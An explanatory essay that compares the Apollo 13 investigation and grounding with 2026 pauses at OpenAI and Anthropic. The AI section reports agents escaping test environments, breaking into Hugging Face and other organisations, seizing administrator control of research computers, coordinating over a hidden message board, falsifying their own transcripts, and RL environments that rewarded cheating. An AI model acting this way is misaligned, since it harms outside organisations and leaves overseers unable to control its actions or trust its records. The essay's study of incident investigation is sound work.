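# The Apollo 13 investigation and grounding as a precedent for pausing frontier AI after an incident

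## Apollo 13 and the AI pauses of 2026: the events compared

Apollo 13 was NASA's third attempt to land people on the Moon. It launched from Florida on 11 April 1970. An oxygen tank failed two days into the flight, and the three astronauts returned safely without landing on the Moon. NASA did not fly another crew until a review board had reported and engineers had changed the spacecraft. The next crewed mission, Apollo 14, launched on 31 January 1971.

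In the summer and autumn of 2026, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic also paused work after their models acted on the open internet in ways nobody had authorised, in some cases breaking into other organisations' computers. The companies halted some training, testing and internal use of the models, and restarted most of it within days or weeks.

Both responses were pauses, deliberate and temporary stops to a defined activity by people who intended to restart it. A pause in flying is usually called a grounding. The analogy could easily hold for one part of a pause and fail for another. Crewed spacecraft flew a few times a year at most, while a large AI company trains and tests models all the time. This section starts with the dates because common accounts of both events get some of them wrong.

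### Apollo 13 and the flight after it

The Apollo spacecraft had three parts. The crew travelled in the command module. The service module, attached behind it, held the oxygen tanks and the fuel cells, which combined oxygen with hydrogen to make electricity. The lunar module was a separate craft designed to take two of the three men down to the Moon's surface.

James Lovell, John Swigert and Fred Haise were about 205,000 miles from Earth on 13 April when they reported an electrical fault and a loud bang. According to NASA's anniversary account, *50 Years Ago*, this happened about 55 hours and 55 minutes into the flight. One of the two oxygen tanks had burst after a short circuit in damaged wiring. The other then slowly lost pressure, and without oxygen the fuel cells could not make electricity. The crew gave up the landing, used the lunar module as a lifeboat and splashed down in the Pacific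 on 17 April.

Apollo 13 was therefore a near miss, but NASA treated it as seriously as a loss. On the day of the splashdown, NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, and his deputy, George Low, set up the Apollo 13 Review Board under Edgar Cortright, the director of NASA's Langley Research Center. Four days later Paine named seven members, including Neil Armstrong, who had commanded the first Moon landing. The Board investigated for seven weeks, alongside a team from the NASA centre in Houston that had run the mission. Cortright released the final report at a press conference in Washington on 15 June 1970 and presented the findings to a House of Representatives committee the next day. Engineers at NASA and at North American Rockwell, the main contractor for the command and service modules, then redesigned the oxygen system for Apollo 14 and later missions.

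The grounding lasted 289 days, or about nine and a half months, from splashdown on 17 April 1970 to the launch of Apollo 14 on 31 January 1971, though some accounts call it "year-long". Counting from the tank failure adds four days. Roughly four-fifths of the grounding, 230 days, came after the Board published its report on day 59.

The accident caused only part of the 289 days without a crewed flight. Apollo 14 was already scheduled to launch in October 1970, so NASA would have flown no crew for five or six months after Apollo 13 even if nothing had gone wrong. NASA attributes the slip from October to January to the investigation and the redesign, which means the programme was delayed by only three to four months. This matters for any comparison with AI because NASA could do much of its investigating in time when it had not planned to fly anyway. A company that trains models continuously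 has no such slack and loses a day of work for every day it pauses.

### Training, internal use and release

Grounding a spacecraft means it does not fly. An AI company has no single activity equivalent to flight, so readers learn very little from "OpenAI paused" or "Anthropic paused" unless they know which activity stopped.

The models at issue are frontier models, which are among the most capable in existence. Companies build them in stages. The first main stage is pretraining, in which the model learns from very large amounts of data. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as learning by trial and error to maximise a reward. The model works in an "environment", which supplies a task, such as repairing a program, along with tools and a way to score the result. Training then makes high-scoring behaviour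 more likely.

The difference between pretraining and RL helps explain why the companies' pauses in summer 2026 fell mainly on RL and testing. During pretraining, a model predicts data. During RL, it often acts by running code and calling other software, and it may have a network connection. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had counted its frontier RL runs among its riskiest work for this reason.

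Companies test models during and after training, and call this evaluation. In a cybersecurity evaluation, staff ask the model to break into computers set aside for the exercise, to learn how well it does this before anyone outside the company can use it. Running a model, for a test or for ordinary work, is called "inference". A company can stop either training or inference while continuing the other.

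Internal use means that a company runs an unreleased model for its own work. Release, also called deployment, means making the model available to customers or the public. *Managing frontier AI risk* divides OpenAI's safeguards in much the same way, with one set for research, a second for internal deployment and a third for external deployment. Withholding a release, as OpenAI did with a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, is also a pause, but the three episodes below all began in training or testing. A model can harm outsiders before it has any customers, whereas a spacecraft is dangerous mainly to the people who fly in it.

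### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July and August 2026

Between 10 and 13 July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. An OpenAI security alert flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, staff connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. This chronology comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

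Nine days passed between the start of the break-in and the alert. NASA knew immediately that something had gone wrong on Apollo 13, because the crew heard the bang and controllers in Houston saw the spacecraft's signal drop out for 1.8 seconds just before the crew reported it.

OpenAI then paused several activities at different times and for different lengths of time. On 19 July it began shutting down the evaluation runs involved. Immediately after the incident, it also stopped running frontier models on its research computers if a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way to run code "fairly quickly" and reviewed the remaining work item by item to decide what could restart.

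On 18 August OpenAI announced another pause, the best known of them. It had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, but it gave no start or end date. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold while staff trained and tested at smaller scale, and remained on hold in the company's next account, on 26 August. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety. Other research and work on customer products continued.

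It is less clear than the headlines suggested how much of this was a response to the break-in, because OpenAI gave a second reason. By 7 August it had determined that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of ability in cyberattack under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own policy on dangerous capabilities. Forlini reported that the framework had already committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, and that the company told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The first shutdowns were clearly a response to the incident, since they began on the day of the alert, but the hold on the largest run may have been due as much to Astra. Many of Astra's own training and testing jobs were also on hold in August until staff could move them to more secure systems.

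NASA published its findings seven and a half months before it flew again, whereas OpenAI restarted some training before it published. OpenAI's technical report on the incident came out on 26 August, 38 days after the alert, which was faster than the Apollo 13 Review Board. But on 18 August the company was already describing the two-week RL pause in the past tense. Only the largest run, which was still on hold when the report came out, roughly followed NASA's sequence.

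### Anthropic, July and August 2026

OpenAI's disclosure led to Anthropic's pause. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing its old test records, eventually covering 141,006 runs. It found that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The incidents, the earliest from April, had gone unnoticed for up to three months. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed the access either.

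The first pause began on 23 July, when Anthropic halted all cyber evaluations after staff saw records in which Claude might have reached the internet, according to the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review had begun that day, and staff did not identify the three incidents until the next. Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a further case from its own testing, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

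The wider pause became public a month later. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, the company described three stops on models it had not yet released:

- It paused cyber evaluations by outside partners, which had restarted under new rules by the end of August.
- It paused its own cyber evaluations "briefly", and these were running again too.
- It paused the higher-risk RL environments for "several weeks". Most RL had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for a person to review them and others for a new version of the monitoring software.

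Anthropic gave no dates for the RL pause. The phrase "several weeks" suggests that it was longer than OpenAI's two weeks, but outsiders can't confirm this. It was also narrower in one respect, since Anthropic sorted its environments by risk and stopped only the riskier ones, while OpenAI described a pause in RL on a whole group of models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* contrasted the news with the company's earlier position that there would be no immediate need to pause as long as it kept to its safety guardrails.

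Nolan reported that some people in the industry saw both companies' training pauses as a direct result of an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter, which appeared on 28 July and was signed by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, asked the US government to help build a way of slowing frontier AI development if necessary. The earliest stops, OpenAI's on 19 July and Anthropic's on 23 July, came too early for the letter to have caused them, but it could have played a part in the RL pauses, which have no public start dates.

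Anthropic's summer stop followed a separate one earlier in the year. In April 2026, the company froze all changes to its production RL environments for roughly a month because faulty environments were arriving faster than staff could check them. It had found that some environments rewarded cheating and that a fraction of training runs had used data they should not have. It required every repaired environment to pass a new certification before it could enter another training run. The April freeze is in some ways closer to what engineers did to Apollo's oxygen system than anything in the summer, but it was a response to accumulating defects rather than to an outside break-in or other incident.

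### OpenAI again, September 2026

On 20 September an OpenAI research model reached the public internet during a training task that its developers had intended to run offline. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's own report, the company first stopped that training run. It later decided to stop all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any inference in which those models could use tools.

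The second decision became public on Friday 25 September. OpenAI's report, as quoted by IANS, links the pause to the incident of 20 September, as does later coverage of the restart. The headline of Condon (2026), *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, implies a different cause. Condon reported that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed a review of how its AI agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. Those events probably explain some of the alarm around the announcement, but they are unlikely to have triggered the pause.

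OpenAI restarted training on 1 October. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported this on 23 October and added that the company had tightened its security and barred internet access in the meantime. A shorter version of the story, KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, says that internal use of the frontier models resumed on the same day as reinforcement learning. It also dates the incident to 2 September, which is hard to reconcile with the better date of 20 September, taken from OpenAI's report.

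On that dating, the restart came 11 days after the incident. The wider pause lasted about six days from its announcement. On paper, it covered training, evaluation and tool use for all of the most capable models, which was more than the summer's two-week pause had covered. Yet OpenAI considered the event it followed less severe. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote on the day of the announcement that the Hugging Face break-in was "still the most severe event we've seen", as Condon reported. In these two cases, at least, the scope of the pause did not correspond to the amount of harm. OpenAI also said that it expected to have to pause again.

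### The parts of a pause

The 289-day pause after Apollo 13 covered every crewed flight of a national space programme, while the 11-day AI pause covered some uses of some models at one company. Because the pauses differ in more than length, a useful comparison has to consider seven parts of each separately. The trigger is the event or finding that starts the pause, and the scope is the set of activities that stop. The investigation establishes what went wrong, and the repair changes the system. The restart decision is the decision, on stated evidence, that the activity may resume. The last two parts are the pause's duration and who has the authority to order the stop and the restart.

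| | Apollo 13 | OpenAI, July 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Date of incident** | 13 April 1970 | 10–13 July | Earliest in April; found 23–24 July | 20 September |
| **Trigger** | Failure of an oxygen tank in flight | Security alert on 19 July; Astra finding by 7 August | Suspicious test records on 23 July | Model reached the internet in training |
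| **Scope** | All NASA crewed flights | RL on latest models meant for release; largest planned RL run; some evaluation and tool use | Cyber evaluations; higher-risk RL environments | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models |
| **Investigation** | Review Board; report on 15 June 1970 | Company report on 26 August, with a separate outside report | Company analysis; outside review planned | Company report, public by 27 September |
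| **Repair** | Redesigned oxygen system | Stronger isolation and monitoring | Stronger isolation and monitoring; rules for outside testers | Tighter security; no internet access in frontier training |
| **Restart** | Apollo 14 launch, 31 January 1971 | RL by 18 August; largest run still on hold on 26 August | Cyber evaluations and most RL by 31 August | 1 October |
| **Duration** | 289 days from splashdown | Two weeks for RL | "Several weeks" for higher-risk RL | 11 days from the incident; about six from the announcement |
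| **Authority** | NASA, a government agency | The company | The company | The company |

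## How the review board established why the oxygen tank failed

NASA already had a rule for failed missions when Apollo 13 came home. Under an instruction of April 1966, the office that ran a programme investigated its own failures and reported the causes to NASA's deputy administrator, who could also order an independent investigation. A mission counted as a failure if it missed a major objective, so Apollo 13 would have qualified even if the crew had never been in danger. NASA used both kinds of investigation at once for Apollo 13.

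### The Board's mandate and members

Paine and Low appointed Cortright in a memorandum of 17 April 1970, reprinted at the front of the Board's report (Apollo 13 Review Board, 1970). They asked the Board to establish the probable cause or causes of the accident, judge how well the crew and ground staff had recovered from it, and recommend corrective action. Cortright could order further investigations and set his own procedures. The Board would report directly to Paine and Low, who would also arrange the release of its findings to Congress and the public.

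Three days later the two men asked the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress had created, to check the Board's procedures and findings and to report within ten days of the Board. They also wrote to Dale Myers, the head of NASA's Office of Manned Space Flight, which ran Apollo. Myers had to support the Board while developing his own recommendations for Apollo 14, and he kept full responsibility for the programme. NASA (1970) announced that its decisions on Apollo 14 would depend on the findings of the Board, the Panel and Myers's office.

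On 21 April, Paine and Low appointed senior people from several parts of government to the board. Besides Armstrong, the appointees included the directors of two NASA centres, John Clark and Hans Mark; an Air Force general, Walter Hedrick; and Milton Klein, who managed a nuclear rocket office that NASA shared with the Atomic Energy Commission. Robert Allnutt and Vincent Johnson came from NASA headquarters. Four observers also had direct access to Cortright. One, Charles Harrington, chaired the safety panel and ran a private nuclear company. Another, James Wilson, worked for the House committee that oversaw NASA.

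Cortright divided the detailed work among four panels of specialists, each with a Board member overseeing it:

- The Mission Events Panel compiled a chronology of the flight from telemetry (the measurements that the spacecraft radioed to Earth), recordings and interviews.
- The Manufacturing and Test Panel traced the history of the tank from the factory to the launch pad.
- The Design Panel worked out how the tank could have failed and looked for similar hazards elsewhere in the spacecraft.
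- The Project Management Panel examined how NASA and its contractors had organised the work and passed information to each other.

### How independent the Board was

Most of the Board's members came from outside Apollo. Armstrong was the only one who worked at the Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston, which managed the spacecraft, and none of the eight worked in Myers's headquarters office. But the Board was less separate from Apollo than its members' job titles suggest. Cortright had been a deputy in the manned spaceflight office from 1967 until he took over Langley in 1968, the two years when the tank was passing from one contractor to the next.

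Two of the panels also had Apollo staff on them. The Mission Events Panel included a Houston flight director and the head of spacecraft operations at Kennedy Space Center, the launch site. The Design Panel included a project officer for the command and service modules. The Manufacturing and Test Panel and the Project Management Panel, which had to judge how people had built, handled and managed the tank, had no members from Houston, Kennedy or Myers's office.

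The Board relied on the organisation it was investigating for much of its evidence. James McDivitt, an Air Force colonel and astronaut, led Houston's parallel investigation. According to the Apollo 13 Review Board's *Board History and Procedures*, the Board generally took its factual data from Houston, and its members regularly attended the Houston team's daily meetings. The Board's *Board Administrative Procedures* (1970) required each panel chairman to use Houston's data and expertise, but also to make enough independent checks to confirm the key findings. Panels had to report any minority view to the Board. Cortright could take control of data or equipment, but if this might delay the programme, he had to keep control for as short a time as possible.

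On 4 May the Board sent out a formal list of 62 requests for data, analyses and tests. Cortright or a Board monitor had to approve each test, and the request then went through Houston's Apollo programme office, which kept the master file. Several hundred people carried out nearly a hundred tests and analyses in about six weeks. Houston did most of this work. Other NASA centres and several companies did the rest, including Beech Aircraft, which had built the tank, and North American Rockwell, which had installed it. The Board sent people to watch many of the tests.

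Despite all these opportunities to steer the investigation, Houston does not seem to have done so, at least on the central question. The most damaging discovery came from a Houston test in late May, and it implicated Houston's own engineers, who had never checked that the tank's safety switches suited the launch site's power supply. The Board called this "a serious oversight in which all parties shared", meaning NASA and both contractors.

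The Apollo 13 inquiry was an internal NASA investigation that outsiders observed. NASA's two most senior officials chose the Board's members and received its report, and Cortright gave Low progress reports along the way. Wilson observed for Congress, which questioned NASA soon afterwards, in the House on 16 June and in the Senate two weeks later, where Paine and Cortright testified (U.S. Senate, 1970). The record of the House hearing, *The Apollo 13 Accident* (House Committee on Science and Astronautics, 1970), opens with the committee's chairman, George Miller, commending Paine for his choice of Board.

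### From the factory to the launch pad

Each of the spacecraft's two oxygen tanks could hold 320 pounds (145 kg) of oxygen, so cold and at such high pressure that it behaved as a single dense fluid. Electric heaters kept up the pressure as the crew used the oxygen, and two fans stirred it. The fan motors and their wires sat in the oxygen. The wires had Teflon insulation, which burns in dense oxygen once ignited. During assembly, workers had to pull these wires through a narrow conduit at the top of the tank, where they could not see whether they were scraping the insulation. After they welded the tank shut, nobody could inspect the wires again.

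The fullest account of what went wrong with tank no. 2 is the Apollo 13 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations, and Recommendations*, a chapter of the final report. It begins with the tube through which ground staff filled and emptied the tank. The tube consisted of two Teflon sleeves and a short metal pipe. If each piece was at the wrong extreme of its permitted size, the tube might not quite reach from one end to the other. The Board thought this tank probably had a loose tube when it left Beech in May 1967.

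On 21 October 1968, workers at North American's plant in Downey, California, were removing the shelf that held both oxygen tanks from Apollo 10's service module, but they had left one bolt in place. The front of the shelf rose about two inches before the lifting fixture broke and the shelf fell back. *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch site, reports that North American's officials analysed the incident and concluded that it had done no damage. They retested the shelf without filling the tanks with liquid oxygen, and those tests could not have revealed a leak in the fill tube. A month later the shelf was installed in Apollo 13's service module.

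The tube caused no visible trouble until March 1970, when staff at Kennedy filled the tanks for a countdown rehearsal and then tried to empty them to about half. They normally did this by pushing oxygen gas in through a vent to drive the liquid out through the fill tube. Tank no. 1 emptied as expected, but tank no. 2 was still 92 per cent full. A loose tube would explain this, because the gas could escape through the gap and up the fill line without pushing much liquid out.

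On 27 March the Kennedy staff improvised by switching on the tank's heaters to boil off the oxygen. They turned on the fans about an hour and a half later. After six hours the tank was still 35 per cent full, so they began raising the pressure to about 300 pounds per square inch (psi) and releasing it. The tank was empty after five rounds, by which time the heaters had been running for about eight hours. The staff repeated the procedure for a shorter time on 30 March, after testing whether the tank would fill properly.

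Two thermostatic switches should have made long heating safe by cutting the current when the heaters reached about 80°F (27°C), but they were not rated for the voltage used on the ground. North American's original 1962 specification called for 28 volts, which is what the spacecraft supplied. In 1965 the company told Beech that the heaters would run on 65 volts on the ground, to pressurize the tank faster. Beech did not change the specification of the switches, which were rated for 30 volts, and neither North American nor NASA noticed.

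The mismatch had gone unnoticed because a closed switch could carry the current at 65 volts without harm. A switch would fail only when it began to open, because the current would then arc across the gap and weld the contacts together. No switch had ever had to open under load before, on the ground or in flight, because operators had used the heaters only in fairly full, cold tanks. Beech had checked that the switches opened and closed by cycling them in an oven, but without the heater current flowing through them.

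At Kennedy the switches welded shut as they began to open. The heaters kept running, and parts of the heater tube probably reached about 1,000°F (540°C), hot enough to crack the Teflon on nearby fan wires or burn it away. The tank's temperature reading went off the top of its scale, and an ammeter on the heater panel would have shown that current was still flowing, but nobody recognised the problem. Managers discussed the loose tube rather than the heat and went ahead with the launch.

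### The last ninety seconds

From then on the tank was dangerous whenever it contained oxygen and had electrical power, but it worked for more than two days in space. The crew ran the fans at least three times after the 46th hour of the flight. The only abnormality was that the oxygen quantity gauge failed just as they switched the fans on at 46 hours 40 minutes.

At 55 hours 53 minutes, flight controllers asked the crew to turn on the fans again. The Apollo 13 Review Board reconstructed the rest from telemetry:

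| Time after tank no. 2's fans came on | What the instruments recorded | What the Board concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | An 11.1-ampere spike in current | Short circuit in the fan wiring; one fan stopped |
| 16 seconds | Tank pressure began to rise from 887 psi | Wire insulation was burning |
| 18–21 seconds | A drop in voltage, then a 22.9-ampere spike | Two more short circuits; the second fan stopped |
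| 71 seconds | Tank temperature began to rise | The fire had reached the temperature sensor |
| 85 seconds | Pressure peaked at 1,008 psi, then fell | The relief valve opened |
| 93 seconds | Sudden movement of the spacecraft, then loss of signal | The tank system failed |

The escaping oxygen blew off the panel covering that side of the service module, and the panel hit an antenna, which explains the 1.8-second gap in the signal. The shock also closed the valves that fed oxygen to two of the three fuel cells. It probably cracked a pipe or damaged a valve on tank no. 1, whose pressure then fell over about 130 minutes until the last fuel cell could no longer run.

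### Reproducing the failure on the ground

The Board could not examine the tank because the crew had jettisoned it with the service module about five hours before splashdown. The crew's photographs did not show the tank's condition, so the Board had to work from telemetry, paperwork, interviews and tests on similar equipment.

Some of the early work ruled out other explanations. When the tank would not empty, the Kennedy staff first suspected a filter in their own equipment, but a test in April ruled it out. The quantity gauge had failed in flight, but a short circuit there could release only about 7 thousandths of a joule, too little to start a fire. The heaters were off when the accident began. The telemetry pointed to the fans, because after the initial spike the current dropped by about as much as one fan would draw.

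Investigators took longer to explain why the fan wires were damaged. By 1 May they had established from Kennedy's records that the heaters had run continuously during the emptying, when they should have switched on and off. In a test that finished on 15 May, Houston engineers recreated the electrical loads and pressure changes in the conduit that carried the wires. The conduit reached only 325°F (163°C) and the engineers saw no damage, which suggested that the emptying procedure was not the cause.

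Engineers in Houston then tested the heater assembly. By 26 May they had found that its surface could reach about 1,000°F, damaging the insulation. During a second run at 65 volts, a thermostatic switch failed in the closed position. The Board learned of this on 27 May, more than five weeks into its work. Two days earlier, it had postponed its final report to 8 June to wait for unrelated tests on the missing panel. Had it finished in May, its report could easily have omitted the switch failure, which explains the overheating. After learning of the failure, the panels revised their drafts, the Board again questioned NASA and contractor staff about how the tank had been emptied, and the report slipped by another week.

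The Apollo 13 Review Board described the most important tests in an appendix. To test the switches, engineers connected a similar one to batteries. It worked normally at 31 volts with up to 3.5 amperes, but at 65 volts it fused shut at 1.5 amperes. The heaters at Kennedy had drawn about 6.5 amperes.

Other engineers baked samples of the wire in a stream of oxygen. The insulation lost almost no weight in an hour at 752°F (400°C). At 860°F (460°C) it lost about a third of its weight in half an hour, and at 932°F (500°C) it lost practically all of it, leaving bare wire. The heaters had therefore been hot enough to strip the wires near them, although nobody could say how much insulation was left on the wires in the Apollo 13 tank.

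Investigators then examined whether a short circuit could have started the fire. From telemetry and fuse tests, they estimated that the short circuit in flight had released 10 to 16 joules. In their experiments, Teflon insulation caught fire in dense oxygen at 8 joules or less, and in one arrangement at under half a joule. However, one sample of heat-damaged wire did not catch fire until the fourth spark, which may help explain how the fans could run several times before the accident.

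To find out how fast such a fire would spread in space, NASA's Lewis Research Center dropped burning bundles of wire down a shaft that gave about five seconds of weightlessness. In the slowest case the flame moved 0.12 inches (3 mm) a second, which was slower than in normal gravity and consistent with the gradual rise in the tank's pressure.

On 4 June the Board watched engineers in Houston burn a full-sized tank. The engineers ignited the lower fan's wires with a hot wire, and the conduit at the top of the tank burst about 57 seconds later. Pressure and temperature followed the same general pattern as in flight, but the process took half to three-quarters as long, probably in part because flames spread faster under gravity. Three of the four film cameras failed to run. The test was strong evidence that burning insulation could destroy the tank, but because the engineers lit the fire deliberately,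 it gave no evidence of how the fire in flight started.

The loss of the outer panel was harder to reproduce. Langley pumped gas into half-scale models of the compartment and blew the panel off completely in several vacuum tests. But the Board's engineers calculated that oxygen escaping through a two-inch hole would produce less than 10 psi in the most realistic cases, and it took roughly 25 psi to blow off the panel. Burning insulation outside the tank could have supplied the difference. In one experiment, the pressure in a simulated compartment rose at 6 psi a second from oxygen alone and at about 42 once the insulation was burning.

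No single test reproduced the whole sequence of events. A simulation at Beech came closest to reproducing the beginning. It repeated the improvised emptying procedure on a tank with a displaced fill tube, and was still running when the Board reported.

### What the Board knew and what it inferred

The Board distinguished in its wording between what it had established and what it thought likely, though it used no formal scale. It stated without qualification that combustion inside tank no. 2 had destroyed it, that the switches could not safely open at 65 volts and that the heating had severely damaged the insulation. It was inconsistent about whether the switches had welded shut, writing in one place that they had failed closed and in another that they were "probably welded shut". The stronger version seems justified, since the voltage records from Kennedy show no sign of the switches opening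 during eight hours of heating.

Two important links in the chain of events were only probable. The Board inferred from telemetry, and from the lack of any other plausible source, that an electric arc in the fan wires had "most probably" started the fire. It also thought the fill tube had probably been loose and had moved during handling.

The dropped shelf is one of the least certain parts of the story. The Board judged the probability that the fall had damaged the tank to be "rather low", but accepted that it could have shifted a tube that was already loose. Road and air transport could have done the same. Whatever the cause, the records show that the tank would not empty, and the later steps in the failure followed from that.

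The Board could not say exactly where the fire began, why the pressure levelled off for 15 seconds before rising again, or how the panel came off. It also could not connect the earlier failure of the quantity gauge to the fire. It still considered the evidence sufficient to go ahead with corrective action. This was reasonable, because taking the wiring and the most combustible materials out of the oxygen would help wherever the first spark had been. Cortright recessed the Board instead of dissolving it, so that it could meet again later in the year and revise its conclusions if the remaining tests contradicted them.

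### Findings, determinations and recommendations

The Board set out 52 numbered groups of findings, each followed by determinations. The findings are mostly facts from telemetry, documents, interviews or tests, and the determinations are the conclusions the Board drew from them. A separate list of recommendations comes at the end.

For example, Group 28, on the spacecraft's warning system, leads to a specific recommendation. Its main finding was that the pressure in tank no. 2 passed the alarm level of 975 psi about 24 seconds before the tank failed, but no alarm sounded. A warning about low pressure in a hydrogen tank was already active, and the system could not raise a second alarm for the same group of equipment. A light should also have come on in Mission Control, but nobody there saw it, and the Board could not establish whether it had lit.

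The Board determined from these facts that an existing warning could hide a new fault. It also determined that an alarm would not have saved the tank, because there was too little time left to act, but might have helped the crew and controllers work out what had happened. It therefore recommended changing the system so that one alarm could not block another, and giving Mission Control a second alarm that staff could not easily overlook.

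The format makes the argument easy to check, because a reader can accept that the alarm did not sound and still disagree about how much that mattered. The Board recommended fixing the fault even though it concluded that the fault had not caused the accident or made it worse.

### Why the Board ruled out chance

The Apollo 13 Review Board blamed the accident on "an unusual combination of mistakes, coupled with a somewhat deficient and unforgiving design", not on "a chance malfunction in a statistical sense". According to NASA, Cortright used almost the same words at his press conference.

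The Board's verdict ruled out a random failure of the kind engineers expect in a small proportion of sound parts. Beech had ordered its switches for the whole series of tanks, and another of them would probably have suffered the same damage after eight hours of heating at 65 volts. If tank no. 2 had failed at random, NASA would have needed to ask how often such tanks fail and whether that rate was acceptable, and it might reasonably have flown an identical tank again.

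Tanks of this type had worked for thousands of hours in space, but in that time no switch had needed to open, so their good record was no evidence that the switches would work when needed.

Chance played a part in the everyday sense. If the fill tube had fitted tightly, the tank would have emptied normally and the unsuitable switches would probably have caused no harm, as on earlier flights.

Few of the mistakes involved breaking a rule. The Kennedy staff kept within the voltage and current limits in their instructions, which set no time limit. They changed the emptying procedure through the approved system and consulted the right organisations first, mostly by telephone, though some of the information exchanged was incomplete or wrong. The Board found that the specifications were inadequate. It also concluded that the people responsible would have replaced the tank if they had known about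 the long heating and the failed switches.

The Board approved of the tank's metal shell and of storing oxygen in this form. It called the design "unforgiving" because the tank contained motors, wiring and combustible materials together, so one damaged wire could start a fire, and nobody could inspect the wires after assembly. NASA already had good reason to look for such hazards, because a fire in pure oxygen had killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts during a launch pad test in January 1967. Engineers examined the service module's high-pressure oxygen system after that fire but missed the danger in the tanks.

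## How the 2026 AI incidents were investigated

OpenAI did not know at first that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. On 17 July 2026, it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data. Three days later, while following up its own security alert, it found Hugging Face credentials among files that its models had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same event.

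The models were running as agents, meaning that each copy worked through a task over many steps, running code and using other software. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag", as proof. Two models took part in the attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public. The other, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved.

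### OpenAI's own inquiry

OpenAI ran the main investigation itself. It described a "whole-of-company response" in its technical report, with teams reporting to senior executives, but named no equivalent of Edgar Cortright, who chaired the Apollo 13 Review Board. Two standing bodies oversaw the work: the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own safety leaders, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

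CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, assisted OpenAI's outside lawyers. According to an update to OpenAI's first disclosure (OpenAI, 2026), CrowdStrike helped check OpenAI's understanding of what the models had done in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks and how they had affected other organisations. It also advised on what to change. Nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that CrowdStrike studied why the models had behaved as they did.

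Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that other AI executives were demanding more details, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions the day before because the investigation was still going on. OpenAI gave a partial account at a security conference on 5 August. On 26 August, 36 days after admitting its part, it published a 37-page technical report and a shorter summary. A 91-page report by outside researchers appeared the same day.

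Hugging Face had published its own analysis in late July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found it more technical than OpenAI's, with code and evidence from the affected systems. She also pointed out that OpenAI's report left out the exact instructions it gave the agents, and OpenAI did not reply when she asked about this. The outside researchers described part of these instructions, reporting that OpenAI told each agent to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail.

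### What METR and Redwood Research examined

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is a joint report by METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and Redwood Research, which studies ways of keeping AI systems under control. It draws on six days at OpenAI's offices. The three researchers took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

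They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions on 29 July. Six covered which models had taken part, what instructions they had received, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and how effective OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned repairs were.

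OpenAI also set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence came from the last week. That period left out the days up to 19 July, when agents gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* singled out this gap because OpenAI's account of what happened on those computers is also brief.

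The original plan was for a single two-day visit. OpenAI invited the researchers back twice, and their conclusions changed as they received more transcripts. A transcript records one agent's actions and its "chain of thought", the reasoning that a model writes out as it works.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **29–31 July** | About 80, then about 200 more, selected by OpenAI | No confident conclusions |
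| **5–6 August** | The same set, about 285 in all | Researchers found that most of the relevant activity was missing |
| **15–16 August** | About 1,300 in all | Nearly complete record; researchers discovered that agents had falsified parts of it |

The researchers also had a copy of an improvised message board. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 later joined the attack.

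The researchers used the board to check whether OpenAI had supplied enough transcripts. On the second visit they picked 100 messages at random and searched for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could identify the agents behind only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. After the third delivery, the researchers traced 99 of 100 messages to a likely author.

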